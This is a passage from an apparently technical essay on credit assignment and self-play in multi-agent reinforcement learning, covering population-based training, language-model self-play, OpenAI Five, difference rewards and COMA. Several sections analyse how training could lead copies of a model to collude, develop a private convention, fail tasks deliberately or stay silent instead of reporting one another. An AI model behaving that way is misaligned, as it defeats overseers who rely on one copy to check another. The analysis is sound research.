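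In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot in the main text, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Both averages hovered around −0.07 in such runs, which is consistent with the reward table. An agent that defects on a fraction d of steps averages −d/2 per step, so one that averages −0.07 must defect on 14% of them. About 93% of its cooperations then follow a cooperation, compared with 43% of its defections, and this is the 50-point gap at which neither action looks better.

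In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 ended up mostly cooperating, a lower rate than the three out of five in the smaller set it includes. All 30 runs had a favourable start, because the experimenters planted one false memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and set the initial state to "cooperate". Without this kind of help, the agent always learned to defect. In the runs that failed to sustain cooperation, the averages settled at about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, so the agent continued to favour defecting. Where cooperation did take hold, it lasted at least 50,000 steps, though Krueger and colleagues haven't proved that it lasts forever.

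The Q-learning result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it isn't much of a guide to how often such training produces behaviour that isn't short-sighted. Carlsmith compares policy gradients to causal decision theory. Q-learning's averages are closer to evidential decision theory, because they credit cooperation for a good state that earlier cooperation produced.

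### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the extra 1 goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

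This takes away the cooperator's benefit, and under PBT it also helps a rival. The outer loop compares learners with one another, so the cooperator has given up reward to improve a rival's rank. GRPO gives the same kind of negative credit weight to sibling attempts, and here the designers want that effect.

Swapping brought both tests back to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also worked on Q-learning, where no run with swapping ended up mostly cooperating. It worked less well in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

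Krueger and colleagues don't explain the exception, but copying may contribute to it. In a fixed rotation, each learner always follows the same neighbour. With 10 learners, the outer loop overwrites two at every step, so neighbours can quickly become copies of each other. A cooperator that follows its own copy then receives roughly as much as it gives.

The remedy failed in a more realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic increases a user's interest in that topic, and users who like what they see are more likely to come back. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. The simulation guarantees that the audience drifts somewhat even under ordinary training. With 20 learners and an interval of 10, PBT made the predictions accurate sooner, but the mix of users changed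 faster, and their interests changed both faster and further. PBT caused more drift than ordinary training only in learners with more than 60% accuracy, and it caused less drift below that level.

Swapping made no significant difference to the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed the learning. The population was larger than the interval, so the timing was right. The trouble seems to be that the copies of the site start with identical users, but each audience then develops in its own way, so a recommender that moves meets readers it hasn't adapted to. In the dilemma, every copy keeps the same reward table, so a learner loses nothing by moving. Krueger and colleagues concluded that swapping isn't appropriate for the news site. Most environments developers would worry about are probably more like the news site than the dilemma.

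### When the next learner is a copy

Context swapping assumes that the next learner to arrive is a competitor. This assumption fails for parallel instances of one model, because the next learner has the same weights.

Suppose a single shared policy runs in 100 copies of the dilemma, and the instances rotate among them after each step. As in the giving game, what the policy learns depends on which rewards the update counts, not on the rotation. The policy learns to defect if the update credits each action only with the acting instance's present reward, and to cooperate if the update also counts the next reward in the same copy of the game, whichever instance receives it.

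Q-learning with one shared pair of averages would do worse than in the original experiment. All the instances would switch between cooperative and uncooperative periods together, so a cooperating instance would usually arrive in a copy that another cooperating instance had just left. Swapping would therefore fail to break the correlation it was meant to break.

Selection raises the same problem if the outer loop chooses between several sets of weights, each running in many instances. Suppose a fraction f of moves take an instance to a place just left by an instance with the same weights, and the rest take it to a place left by a random instance of the other sets. With many sets of weights, the probability of following a cooperator is then higher for cooperators than for defectors by roughly f. Cooperating still lowers an instance's own score by 1/2 and adds 1 to the score of the next instance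 in that place, so cooperative weights outscore the others when f is above about one half. Swapping prevents this only if most moves take an instance to a place left by a different set of weights.

Swapping can also fail when the learners don't share weights, if the outer loop selects them as a group. Suppose there are ten teams of ten different learners, and the outer loop copies whole teams according to their average reward. If the learners rotate within their team, any benefit a learner leaves behind goes to a teammate. A team that always cooperates averages 0 and a team that always defects averages −1/2, so the outer loop favours the cooperating team. In Redwood Research's terms, the teammates' actions share a reward and so belong to one episode. If the learners rotate between teams instead, cooperation helps a rival team and swapping works again. A developer who wants to use swapping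 therefore has to know which units the outer loop copies, and rotate learners between those units.

### From one parameter to a language model

Large-scale training has outer loops too, though they are often informal. Carlsmith's hazy example is researchers who try several learning algorithms and keep the one that works best. He also imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the developer keeps whichever does best in the last game. This puts some pressure on agents to sacrifice earlier games if that helps them in the final one. He thinks such loops may be much weaker than gradient descent, and that researchers' own choices may be weak enough to ignore. The commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* who expects policy gradients to train cooperation away adds that selection between whole policies, as in population-based training, could lead to some collusion.

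Carlsmith's judgement seems right for a developer who compares a handful of finished language models. The effect in the dilemma depended on large populations and frequent copying, and nobody trains a thousand frontier models side by side. The judgement would be less secure for a method that repeatedly copies and discards small add-on modules or checkpoints during training, since those need little enough compute to run in large numbers.

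No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on a language model, including in 2025 and 2026. The existing evidence comes from a policy with one parameter, a predictor with two, a pair of running averages and a small recommender. None of these learners can recognise that a later copy of itself will inherit its situation. A language model might read this in its instructions and cooperate for that reason from the start, without any outer loop.

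A direct version of the test would give a model a series of coding tasks in which each run inherits the files left by the previous run. The developer would score each run only on its own task, and design the tasks so that tidying files hurts the current run slightly less than it helps the next one. Comparing models trained with plain policy gradients to models trained with regular selection between checkpoints would show whether the selection alone makes models tidy up.

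## Language models that play against themselves

Developers train language models against their own copies mainly to get practice material. People take a long time to write problems with checked answers, whereas two copies of a model can play poker continuously and be scored by the rules. How each copy learns to treat the other depends on the game. In poker, a copy can gain only what the other loses, while in bargaining both can gain. In a third arrangement, one copy writes problems for the other to solve and gets a higher reward when the other often fails.

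### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on three two-player text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a version with three cards) and a game of trading resources. One set of weights plays both seats, and each copy's instructions specify its seat. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. The algorithm multiplies everything each seat wrote by that seat's own return, so it is an own-return estimator. As with the chess program, the model would learn nothing from a team return, because the two seats' returns always sum to zero.

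The two seats rarely have equal chances of winning. Late in training, the copy that moved first won 62.4% of the games and the other won 37.6%, so the average return was about 0.25 in the first seat and −0.25 in the second. Without a baseline, the algorithm would on average reinforce the first player's outputs and discourage the second's, largely because of who moved first. Some games are even more lopsided. Rudolph and colleagues calculate that in a small version of Dark Hex, where players can't see each other's moves, the first player always wins under perfect play.

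Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each seat in each game, which they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. Each baseline is a running average of the returns from that seat, with the latest game weighted at 5%. With the figures above, a win counts for about 0.75 in the first seat and 1.25 in the second, and a loss for about −1.25 and −0.75, so the average is zero in both seats. Nearly all of the baseline comes from earlier games, which neither player can now affect, so unlike a group average, it creates no incentive for sabotage.

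Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on maths problems fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues give differing times for this "thinking collapse", between 100 and 200 steps into a 400-step run. They attribute it to noisy updates, which seems right, since this kind of baseline only reduces noise.

With the baselines, playing games improved performance on problems unrelated to games. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on average across eight tests of maths and general reasoning. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems did slightly better than self-play, at 46.0%, and adding self-play after the maths training raised this to 47.9%. A model that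 had already learned to reason at length gained only 1.4 points from self-play, so part of the larger gain may come from practice in writing out a chain of reasoning.

The model's gains in reasoning depended heavily on its opponent. When it trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, a small Gemini model, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its average on the reasoning tests ended at 33.4%, slightly below where it began. Self-play on the same game brought the average to 43.4%. Throughout self-play, the model won only 51% to 52% of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model can memorize the weaknesses of a fixed opponent, but in self-play the opponent improves along with it.

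### What two opponents could collude for

Collusion between players A and B requires an outcome that both prefer to honest competition. A zero-sum game has no such outcome, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Giving B's reward a credit weight of −1 in A's update would change only the size of the update, since A's return minus B's is twice A's return. B's reward is outside A's episode, but A still learns to reduce it because A can increase its own reward only by reducing B's.

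In *SPIRAL*'s trading game, the two players value wheat, wood and the other resources differently, so a trade can make both richer. But the framework requires one player's return to be the negative of the other's, so such a trade can't raise both returns. This scoring gives each copy of the model a reason to care only about coming out ahead.

A series of zero-sum games still adds up to zero, so playing more games doesn't create a joint gain, but the points system for the series can. Suppose a win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, as in football. Two evenly matched copies that draw twice get 2 points each, while two that take turns losing get 3 each. Training would teach them to trade wins only if each copy's return covered both games. If the algorithm credited each game separately, it would discourage a copy from deliberately losing the first.

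Draws can let both players gain within a single game. If *SPIRAL* gave both players 0.5 for a draw, two equally strong copies would each expect 0 from playing to win and 0.5 from settling for a draw. Training each copy on its own return alone would therefore encourage it to steer towards a draw.

Bonuses for valid formatting and short turns can have a similar effect. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, also train a model to play both sides of several games, and they add two rewards to the result of the game. A validly formatted move receives 0.05, while an invalid one receives −10 and ends the game. Short turns also receive a bonus of up to 0.5, which shrinks to zero as the length reaches 2,048 tokens, although Yuan and colleagues call this term a penalty.

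With both additions, a valid turn of 1,000 tokens earns about 0.31, whoever wins. A game of noughts and crosses can last from five to nine moves, and the four extra moves would earn the two copies a combined 1.2 or so. That is too little to make a copy give up a win, which is worth 2 in *MARSHAL*. But if one copy is certain to win, both would gain from delaying the win by a turn. If the term instead subtracted points for long turns, both copies would have a reason to finish quickly. These incentives are inferred from the formula, not from observed stalling.

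Own-return training can find joint gains like these because each copy benefits from its own action, but it won't teach the sacrifice that the giving game requires. Liu and colleagues observed no significant reward hacking in *SPIRAL*, although they warn that a model might find a repetitive strategy that wins without the reasoning the games are meant to teach.

### Copies that bargain

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses negotiation, where both sides can normally gain something, to test how self-play changes when each copy's reward includes the other's score. The experiments used GPT-3.5, which later models have long surpassed, but few other experiments vary this factor so directly.

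Two copies of a model have to divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each copy has its own private values for the items, and the full set is worth at most 10 points to either. They exchange messages, and then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists add up to exactly the full set, each copy gets the items it listed. Otherwise both get nothing.

If the items are worth X points to the first copy and Y to the second, the first copy's reward is

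X + λY

and the second's is Y + λX. Here λ does the job of a credit weight. The experiments used λ = 1, 0 and −1.

Liao and colleagues trained the model in up to ten rounds of 500 games each. In each round, they recorded every game from both sides, kept the recordings with above-average reward, and trained the model to imitate them.

| Version | λ | Mean reward against a copy | Mean reward with humans |
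|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1 | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Competitive | −1 | Always 0 | Not measured; about 95% of trial games ended without a deal |

The first two rows differ mainly because the cooperative reward counts both players' points. In the mixed version, two copies that average 5.8 each earn 11.6 together, compared with 12.1 for the cooperative pair. Rewarding each copy equally for its own and the other's points thus added only half a point to the pair's total.

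A copy rewarded only for its own points still needs a deal. Before training, 6.8% of games between copies ended in a deal. After ten rounds of training, 96.4% did in the mixed version and 91.0% in the cooperative version. Most of the improvement came from the copies following the rules and not inventing items, which both versions reward.

The cooperative weight made more difference to the quality of the deals. In 89.6% of cooperative games, neither side could have gained without the other losing, compared with 46.0% in the mixed version. Cooperative copies often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them, and their conversations grew longer, while those in the mixed version grew shorter. This is roughly what we would expect from the rewards, since a copy can safely reveal its values only to a partner whose reward includes the copy's score.

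### A convention that only the copies understood

In the competitive version (λ = −1), a deal that gives one copy a positive reward gives the other an equally negative one, so the losing copy would do better to wreck the deal. Few games produced a positive reward to learn from, so Liao and colleagues also kept games that ended in a deal worth 0 to both copies. This reintroduced a joint gain, because a tied deal now counted as a success for both copies and ending without a deal did not, even though both outcomes scored 0.

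The copies learned to make deals, but each one submitted the items that the *other* should receive instead of its own. Suppose they agree that A will take three books, and B two hats and a ball. A writes down the hats and the ball, and B writes down the books. The lists still add up to everything on the table, so the deal goes through. If B is a human who correctly asks for the hats and ball, both players request the same items and the deal fails. The model showed no significant improvement against GPT-4 either.

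There is no evidence that the copies intended to deceive anyone. Liao and colleagues explain that when very few games count as successes, training can amplify whatever accidental habit produced those successes. Shared weights make this easier because both copies acquire the habit at once. A private convention like this would be a nuisance for someone who wants to use one copy to check another, even if it began as a mistake.

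*Deal or No Deal?* (2017), which introduced the bargaining game, had dealt with an earlier form of the same problem. When both sides learned, their language drifted away from how people talk. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one side fixed during reinforcement learning, so the learner always had to use language that a partner trained on human dialogue could interpret. According to Liao and colleagues, they also alternated reinforcement learning with further training on human negotiations.

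A frozen partner prevents two copies from inventing a code together, but it also removes the improving opponent that made self-play effective in *SPIRAL*. Liao and colleagues managed without a frozen partner in the cooperative and mixed versions. They suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to overadapt to each other, or that a pretrained language model is less prone to this. However, the cooperative model's results with humans began to decline before the tenth round.

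### Rivals and partners in one model

*MARSHAL* trains one model, Qwen3-4B, on competitive and cooperative games in a single run. The model plays noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker against a copy of itself, and cooperates with the copy in a small version of Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and have to give hints. In Hanabi, both copies earn a reward of 1 for every card that either plays correctly. The same weights therefore learn to lower the other copy's score in the first two games and raise it in Hanabi, and the model can tell which game it is playing only from its input text.

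The training uses a form of GRPO with two changes. First, it credits each turn with the rewards that follow it rather than the whole game's return. Second, it compares each seat only with the same seat in other games, much as *SPIRAL* does. Removing the second change hurt models trained on the competitive games more than those trained on Hanabi, where both seats earn similar amounts. Separating the seats also does more than reduce noise. If they were mixed, both players' scores from the same game would enter one average, which in a bargaining game would give the partner's score a small negative weight.

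Yuan and colleagues then gave the trained models maths and science questions in two existing multi-agent systems. Agents debate in one system and work together in the other, AutoGen.

| Model | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Trained on Hanabi | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| Trained on all three | 76.0% | 82.2% |

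Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games build skill for debate and cooperative games build skill for teamwork. The first claim has some support, although the differences are about a point. The second is doubtful, because the poker model did exactly as well in AutoGen as the Hanabi model. Practice in taking turns with another agent and reading its messages could explain most of the gains, whether that agent is an opponent or a teammate.

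These tests also measure only how often the group finds the right answer, so they can't show whether a model trained partly on Hanabi has learned to help its copies in general, even when it should be competing with them or checking their work. One way to find out would be to have the model bargain with a copy of itself and with an unrelated opponent of equal skill, then compare how much it concedes to each.

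### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play with two different roles. A proposer writes short programming tasks, and a solver with the same weights tries to solve them. The solver might get a program and its input and have to work out the output, or get the program and its output and have to find an input that would produce it. Running the program shows whether the answer is right.

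The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives 1 minus the solve rate (the share of the solver's attempts that succeed), or 0 if every attempt fails. This is meant to produce tasks that are hard enough to be worth practising but not impossible.

Suppose the solver makes four attempts at each task, and for now let a wrong answer earn 0:

| Correct attempts | Solve rate | Proposer's reward | Average solver reward | Sum | Sum with the solver's reward at half weight |
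|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When at least one attempt succeeds, the rewards add up to 1, so whatever the proposer gains, the solver loses, as in poker. Their only common interest is avoiding tasks that the solver never gets right.

If the solver could get a task right all four times but fails one attempt on purpose, the proposer's reward rises from 0 to 0.25. However, *Absolute Zero* rewards each response according to its own role, so the failed attempt loses its reward of 1 and receives none of the proposer's gain. Training therefore gives the solver no reason to fail on purpose, even though failing would help the proposer, another copy with the same weights.

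If the two roles shared a pooled return, the answer would depend on how the developer weighted them. With equal weights, failing once makes no difference to the sum. If the solver's average counts for half as much as the proposer's reward, the pooled return is highest when the solver answers correctly once and fails three times. If it counts for more than the proposer's reward, failing never raises the return. Adding up the four solver rewards also favours success, because it gives their average four times the weight.

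In the actual system, a wrong but properly formatted answer earns −0.5, so deliberate failure loses the solver more reward. It raises a pooled return only if the solver's average has less than two-thirds of the proposer's weight.

The weighting matters because Zhao and colleagues state the training goal as a sum of the proposer's and solver's rewards, with an adjustable coefficient on the solver's. Taken literally, maximising this sum over the shared model weights would account for how the solver's skill affects the proposer's reward, and a low coefficient would favour deliberate failure by the solver. Rewarding each role separately leaves that effect out, as own-return training does in the giving game.

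A developer could easily credit the solver's words with the proposer's reward by accident. This would happen if one transcript contained both the task and the attempt to solve it, and the algorithm applied a single total reward to the whole text. Rewards that mix or pool several agents' results are common in related work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues 84 works and systems. Ten use a purely shared reward, 15 combine several kinds of reward, and only four reward each agent purely individually. Zhang selected the works by hand, so the numbers don't represent the whole field.

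Tasks can also degenerate when the solver does nothing to cause it. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds just once, and a lucky guess counts as a success. For example, a program might scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of four outputs it will produce. On average one attempt in four succeeds, so the task often earns the proposer 0.75, but the solver learns nothing from it. Because the solver never improves at such tasks, their reward stays high, while the reward for a useful task falls as the solver masters it.

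The system built by Zhao and colleagues partly guards against poor tasks. It runs each program and discards invalid tasks, shows the proposer earlier examples, and tells it to write something different. The proposer also earns zero reward when the solver always fails or always succeeds, which removes the incentive to set impossible or trivial problems. None of these measures directly tests whether a task teaches the solver anything. Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as a measure of expected improvement, but the formula uses only the solver's current success rate.

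The reported gains suggest that most tasks were still useful. After training on programming tasks it had made itself, one 7-billion-parameter model raised its average maths score by 10.9 points, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2. A stricter design could measure the solver before and after it practises a task and reward the proposer for the improvement. That would remove the reward for guesswork, but the proposer's episode would then include the score of a later copy of the model.

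## Sharing reward within a team

When copies of a model play on the same side, a developer can choose how much each one gains from the others' success. The sharing can be partial. OpenAI Five, the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game, trained with a weight that set how much reward its copies shared, and its developers raised this weight by hand as the system improved.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

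In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how one network learned to play every hero. Each hero has its own copy of the network, with the same weights but a separate memory, and part of the copy's input identifies the hero it controls.

A match takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward for winning arrives very late. Berner and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards during the match. Some go to the whole team, such as 2.25 points or more for destroying an enemy tower. Others go only to the hero who earned them, such as 0.006 points for each unit of gold.

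A parameter called team spirit, τ, then mixes each hero's reward with the team's average. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's mean is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero collects 500 gold at the start of a match and the other four collect nothing. The raw rewards are 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6. Changing τ changes how the reward is divided but not the total of 3. At τ = 0.3, the hero who collected the gold receives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.28, and each of the others receives 0.18. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.6.

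Collecting terms gives a credit weight of 1 − 0.8τ on a hero's own reward and 0.2τ on each teammate's. These weights determine how much a teammate must benefit before training favours a sacrifice. They also affect the noise in the training signal, because a hero's reward now varies with its teammates' actions. The last column estimates how much more play the algorithm needs to detect an action's effect on the hero's own reward, assuming the five rewards fluctuate independently and by the same amount.

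| τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's | Teammate's gain that justifies losing 1 | Play needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No gain is enough | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | More than 12.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | More than 6 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | More than 2.25 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | More than 1 | 5 |

Berner and colleagues wanted τ = 1, since only the team can win, but they found that a lower value reduces the variance of the gradient early in training, when the heroes are still learning to fight and need a clear signal about their own play. They started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1.0 by the end of the ten-month run. In a later run from scratch, called Rerun, they began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. They planned to continue to 1.0, but Rerun matched the original system's skill first.

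A smaller experiment supports raising τ gradually. Heroes with τ = 0 improved fastest at the start, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The best setting was 0.5 at a medium level of skill, somewhat above that of a hand-written program. This fits the table, in which going from 0 to 0.5 adds only 11% to the play needed. The experiment covered only early training, so it remains a reasonable hypothesis that 1.0 is best later. Berner and colleagues also tried drawing τ at random from four values for each match and telling the heroes which one applied. They hoped that mixing selfish and selfless games would encourage exploration, but soon abandoned the approach.

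Even at τ = 0, the heroes aren't entirely selfish. They still share the rewards for towers and for winning, because τ affects only the rewards that individual heroes earn. In a test that rewarded only the result of the match, every hero on a team received the same reward, so τ could have made no difference. Heroes trained this way learned much more slowly, but they still learned to coordinate fights late in the match.

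Berner and colleagues also subtract the opposing team's average reward from every hero's reward, which gives each opponent a weight of −0.2 at any τ. In 80% of training matches, the latest version of the network played both teams, so ten identical copies were in the game. At τ = 1, training pushed each copy to help the four others on its team and hinder the five on the opposing team.

### Paying an agent for the difference it makes

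Team spirit reduces noise by leaving out some of the teammates' rewards, which changes the goal the heroes learn to pursue. An older idea removes much of the noise without changing that goal. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* starts from the problem that an agent rewarded with the full team score can hardly tell how its own actions affect the score, because so many other agents affect it too, and that this problem gets worse as the team grows.

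Their remedy is a difference reward. It pays agent i the team score minus the score the team would have had if i had been absent or had done some fixed default action, with everyone else's actions unchanged:

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(default, a₋ᵢ)

Here G is the team score, aᵢ is agent i's action and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all its teammates.

If a team of three agents scores one point for each distinct site it covers, and two agents go to site A while one goes to site B, the team scores 2. Under a team reward, all three agents receive 2, although one of the agents at A is unnecessary. If either agent at A had been absent, the score would still have been 2, so each gets a difference reward of 0. Without the agent at B, the score would have been 1, so that agent gets a difference reward of 1.

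A reward of 0 may look like a punishment for the agents at A, but what matters for learning is how the reward changes with the agent's choice. For one of the agents at A, with the other two staying where they are, the options are:

| It goes to | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

Going to C is worth 1 more under either reward.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward "factored" if the overall system benefits whenever the reward increases. The team score is factored by definition. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that any difference reward is also factored, as long as the subtracted term depends only on the other agents' moves. Subtracting that term can make the reward much easier to learn from.

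Tumer and Wolpert tested this on 100 agents that each controlled a measuring device with a known error. Each agent decided whether to include its device in a set, and the aim was to bring the set's average error as close to zero as possible. Agents rewarded with the team result had difficulty learning and did worse than a simple greedy search. The best results came from a version of the difference reward that subtracts the average team result over the agent's possible moves, instead of the result for a single default move. With 1,000 agents, this version did up to 20 times better than the search and was the only method tested that made good use of the additional devices.

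### Why the teammates' rewards stay in

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to the team score encourages it to help its teammates. In the repository example, documentation lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.5. If A's default is "no documentation", A's difference reward is 0 without documentation and 0.4 with it, because the team score includes B's gain of 0.5.

The general proof is short. Write b(a₋ᵢ) for the subtracted term, which depends on what the teammates do but not on what agent i does. If agent i chooses x over y, its reward changes by

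[G(x, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ)] − [G(y, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ)] = G(x, a₋ᵢ) − G(y, a₋ᵢ)

The subtracted term cancels, which leaves exactly the change in the team score. For a policy gradient, the term's average contribution to the update is

b × Σ π(x) ∇ log π(x) = b × Σ ∇π(x) = b × ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over agent i's possible actions x. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. If several copies share weights, the algorithm adds up one such update per copy, and the subtracted term vanishes from each of them.

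A difference reward therefore belongs with the team return in the credit-weight table. If the team score is the sum of everyone's rewards, every credit weight is 1 with or without the subtraction, which changes only the noise.

The giving game shows how much the noise can shrink. In this game, a copy that cooperates loses 1 point and the other copy gains 3. The table below again uses p = 0.5 and takes defecting as the default. The last column subtracts the team return averaged over A's two choices, with B's choice held fixed.

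| A | B | Team return | Push from team return | Push from difference reward | Push after subtracting A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 2 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 2 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average | | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The average push towards cooperation is the same in all three cases. With the plain team return, the algorithm has to estimate it from pushes that range from −1 to +2. The difference reward cuts the variance to a fifth, and subtracting A's average removes it, so a single round is enough to learn the right direction.

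A joint reward gives one copy a reason not to report another, and a difference reward doesn't remove that reason. If copy A's finished task earns the team 1 and a report from copy B reduces that to 0, B's difference reward is −1 for reporting and 0 for staying silent, which is its default. To remove the reason, the developer has to exclude A's success from the score B is trained on.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

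A difference reward requires the score of a situation that didn't occur. In a simple simulator, a developer can reset the game and simulate that situation, which takes one extra simulation for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained teams in the strategy game StarCraft, which they couldn't easily reset to an arbitrary state, so they replaced the extra simulations with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the team's return.

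Their method, COMA, gives the critic information that the agents themselves lack. The critic receives the full state of the game, s, and every agent's action, while each agent has to act on hᵢ, the history of what it has seen and done. This is possible because only training uses the critic. For agent i, the advantage is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σₓ π(x | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, x))

where Q is the critic's prediction and a is the set of actions the agents actually took. The sum runs over everything agent i could have done, weighted by how likely it was to do it, with its teammates' actions held fixed. This is the subtraction in the last column of the giving-game table, and Foerster and colleagues give the same proof that it adds nothing to the expected gradient. It also does away with the need to choose a default action.

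COMA was tested on small battles against the game's built-in AI. One network controlled all the units on a team, with an input identifying each unit. A unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The table gives average win rates over 35 training runs and compares COMA with the better of two methods in each of the other categories.

| Units on each side | Critic sees only what the unit sees | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written script |
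|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

All the learning methods received the same team reward, so the differences in their results come from how well they assign credit, not from the reward itself. Most of the improvement came from giving the critic information about the whole battle. The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points, though the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. In the mixed battle, the average COMA team lost to a simple script that runs forward and concentrates its fire, although the best COMA team narrowly beat it.

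The baseline isn't essential either. *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) reports that agents learning separately, by imitating their own past successes, had higher win rates than COMA's. The COMA figures come from the original COMA paper, so the comparison is less direct than if the same researchers had run both methods.

### Shapley values change the incentive

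Difference rewards can look unfair because they may not add up to the team's score. In the example with three agents, they add up to 1 although the team scored 2, because removing either agent at A leaves the score unchanged while the other is there. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the whole score. If the agents join the team one at a time in random order, and each is credited with the amount by which the score rises when it joins, an agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Each agent at A arrives before the other half the time, so each gets 0.5. The agent at B always adds 1, so the three shares sum to 2.

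Using Shapley values does more than remove noise. A Shapley value also depends on what the agent would have added to smaller teams that never actually play. The agent's own choice affects those amounts, so the cancellation in the proof no longer works.

A two-agent example shows the problem. Covering site A is worth 10 points, covering site B is worth 4, and one agent is already at A.

| The agent goes to | Team score | Difference reward | Shapley value |
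|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 4 | 4 |

The team does better if the agent goes to B, and the difference reward is also higher there. But the agent's Shapley value is higher at A, where it gets half the credit for points its teammate would have earned anyway. Training on Shapley values would therefore teach the agent to duplicate its teammate's work. The teammate's share would fall from 10 to 5, but the agent's reward doesn't count that loss. So dividing the score in a way that seems fair can leave part of a teammate's reward outside the agent's episode.

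Among methods for language-model teams, Zhang lists SHARP as one that assigns Shapley-based credit to whole agents. The example above applies to SHARP to the extent that it trains each agent on that agent's share. Computation is another obstacle for any method of this kind. Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible subset of the team, which means 32 subsets for five agents and 1,024 for ten. Sampling a few of the orders in which agents could join the team takes less computation but brings back some of the noise.

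### Credit for a message

In teams of language models, the action to be credited is often a message. A planner might write an outline, a coder might turn it into a program, and a reviewer might request changes. If the program passes its tests, a plain team reward reinforces every message equally, including any that nearly made it fail.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that shared rewards can encourage free-riding. They train pairs in which one model thinks about a maths problem and another solves it, and compare the pair's result with the result when one model is removed. This method often improved the pair's answers, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

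Free-riding here can come from a weak training signal or from a real incentive. A lazy thinker receives a reward whenever the solver succeeds without help, but a diligent thinker would have received it too, so on average the team reward doesn't favour laziness. The laziness persists because the signal is weak, and counterfactual credit can help with that. If the thinker alone bears the burden of thinking, however, it has a real incentive to skip it, and reducing noise won't remove that incentive. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) deals with agents in this position, which individually bear the burden of obtaining information that others may need. Its method, CREDIT, replays a case with and without the query and gives credit where the information improves the later reward enough to outweigh that burden. CREDIT uses the results to choose better prompts and doesn't change the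 models' weights.

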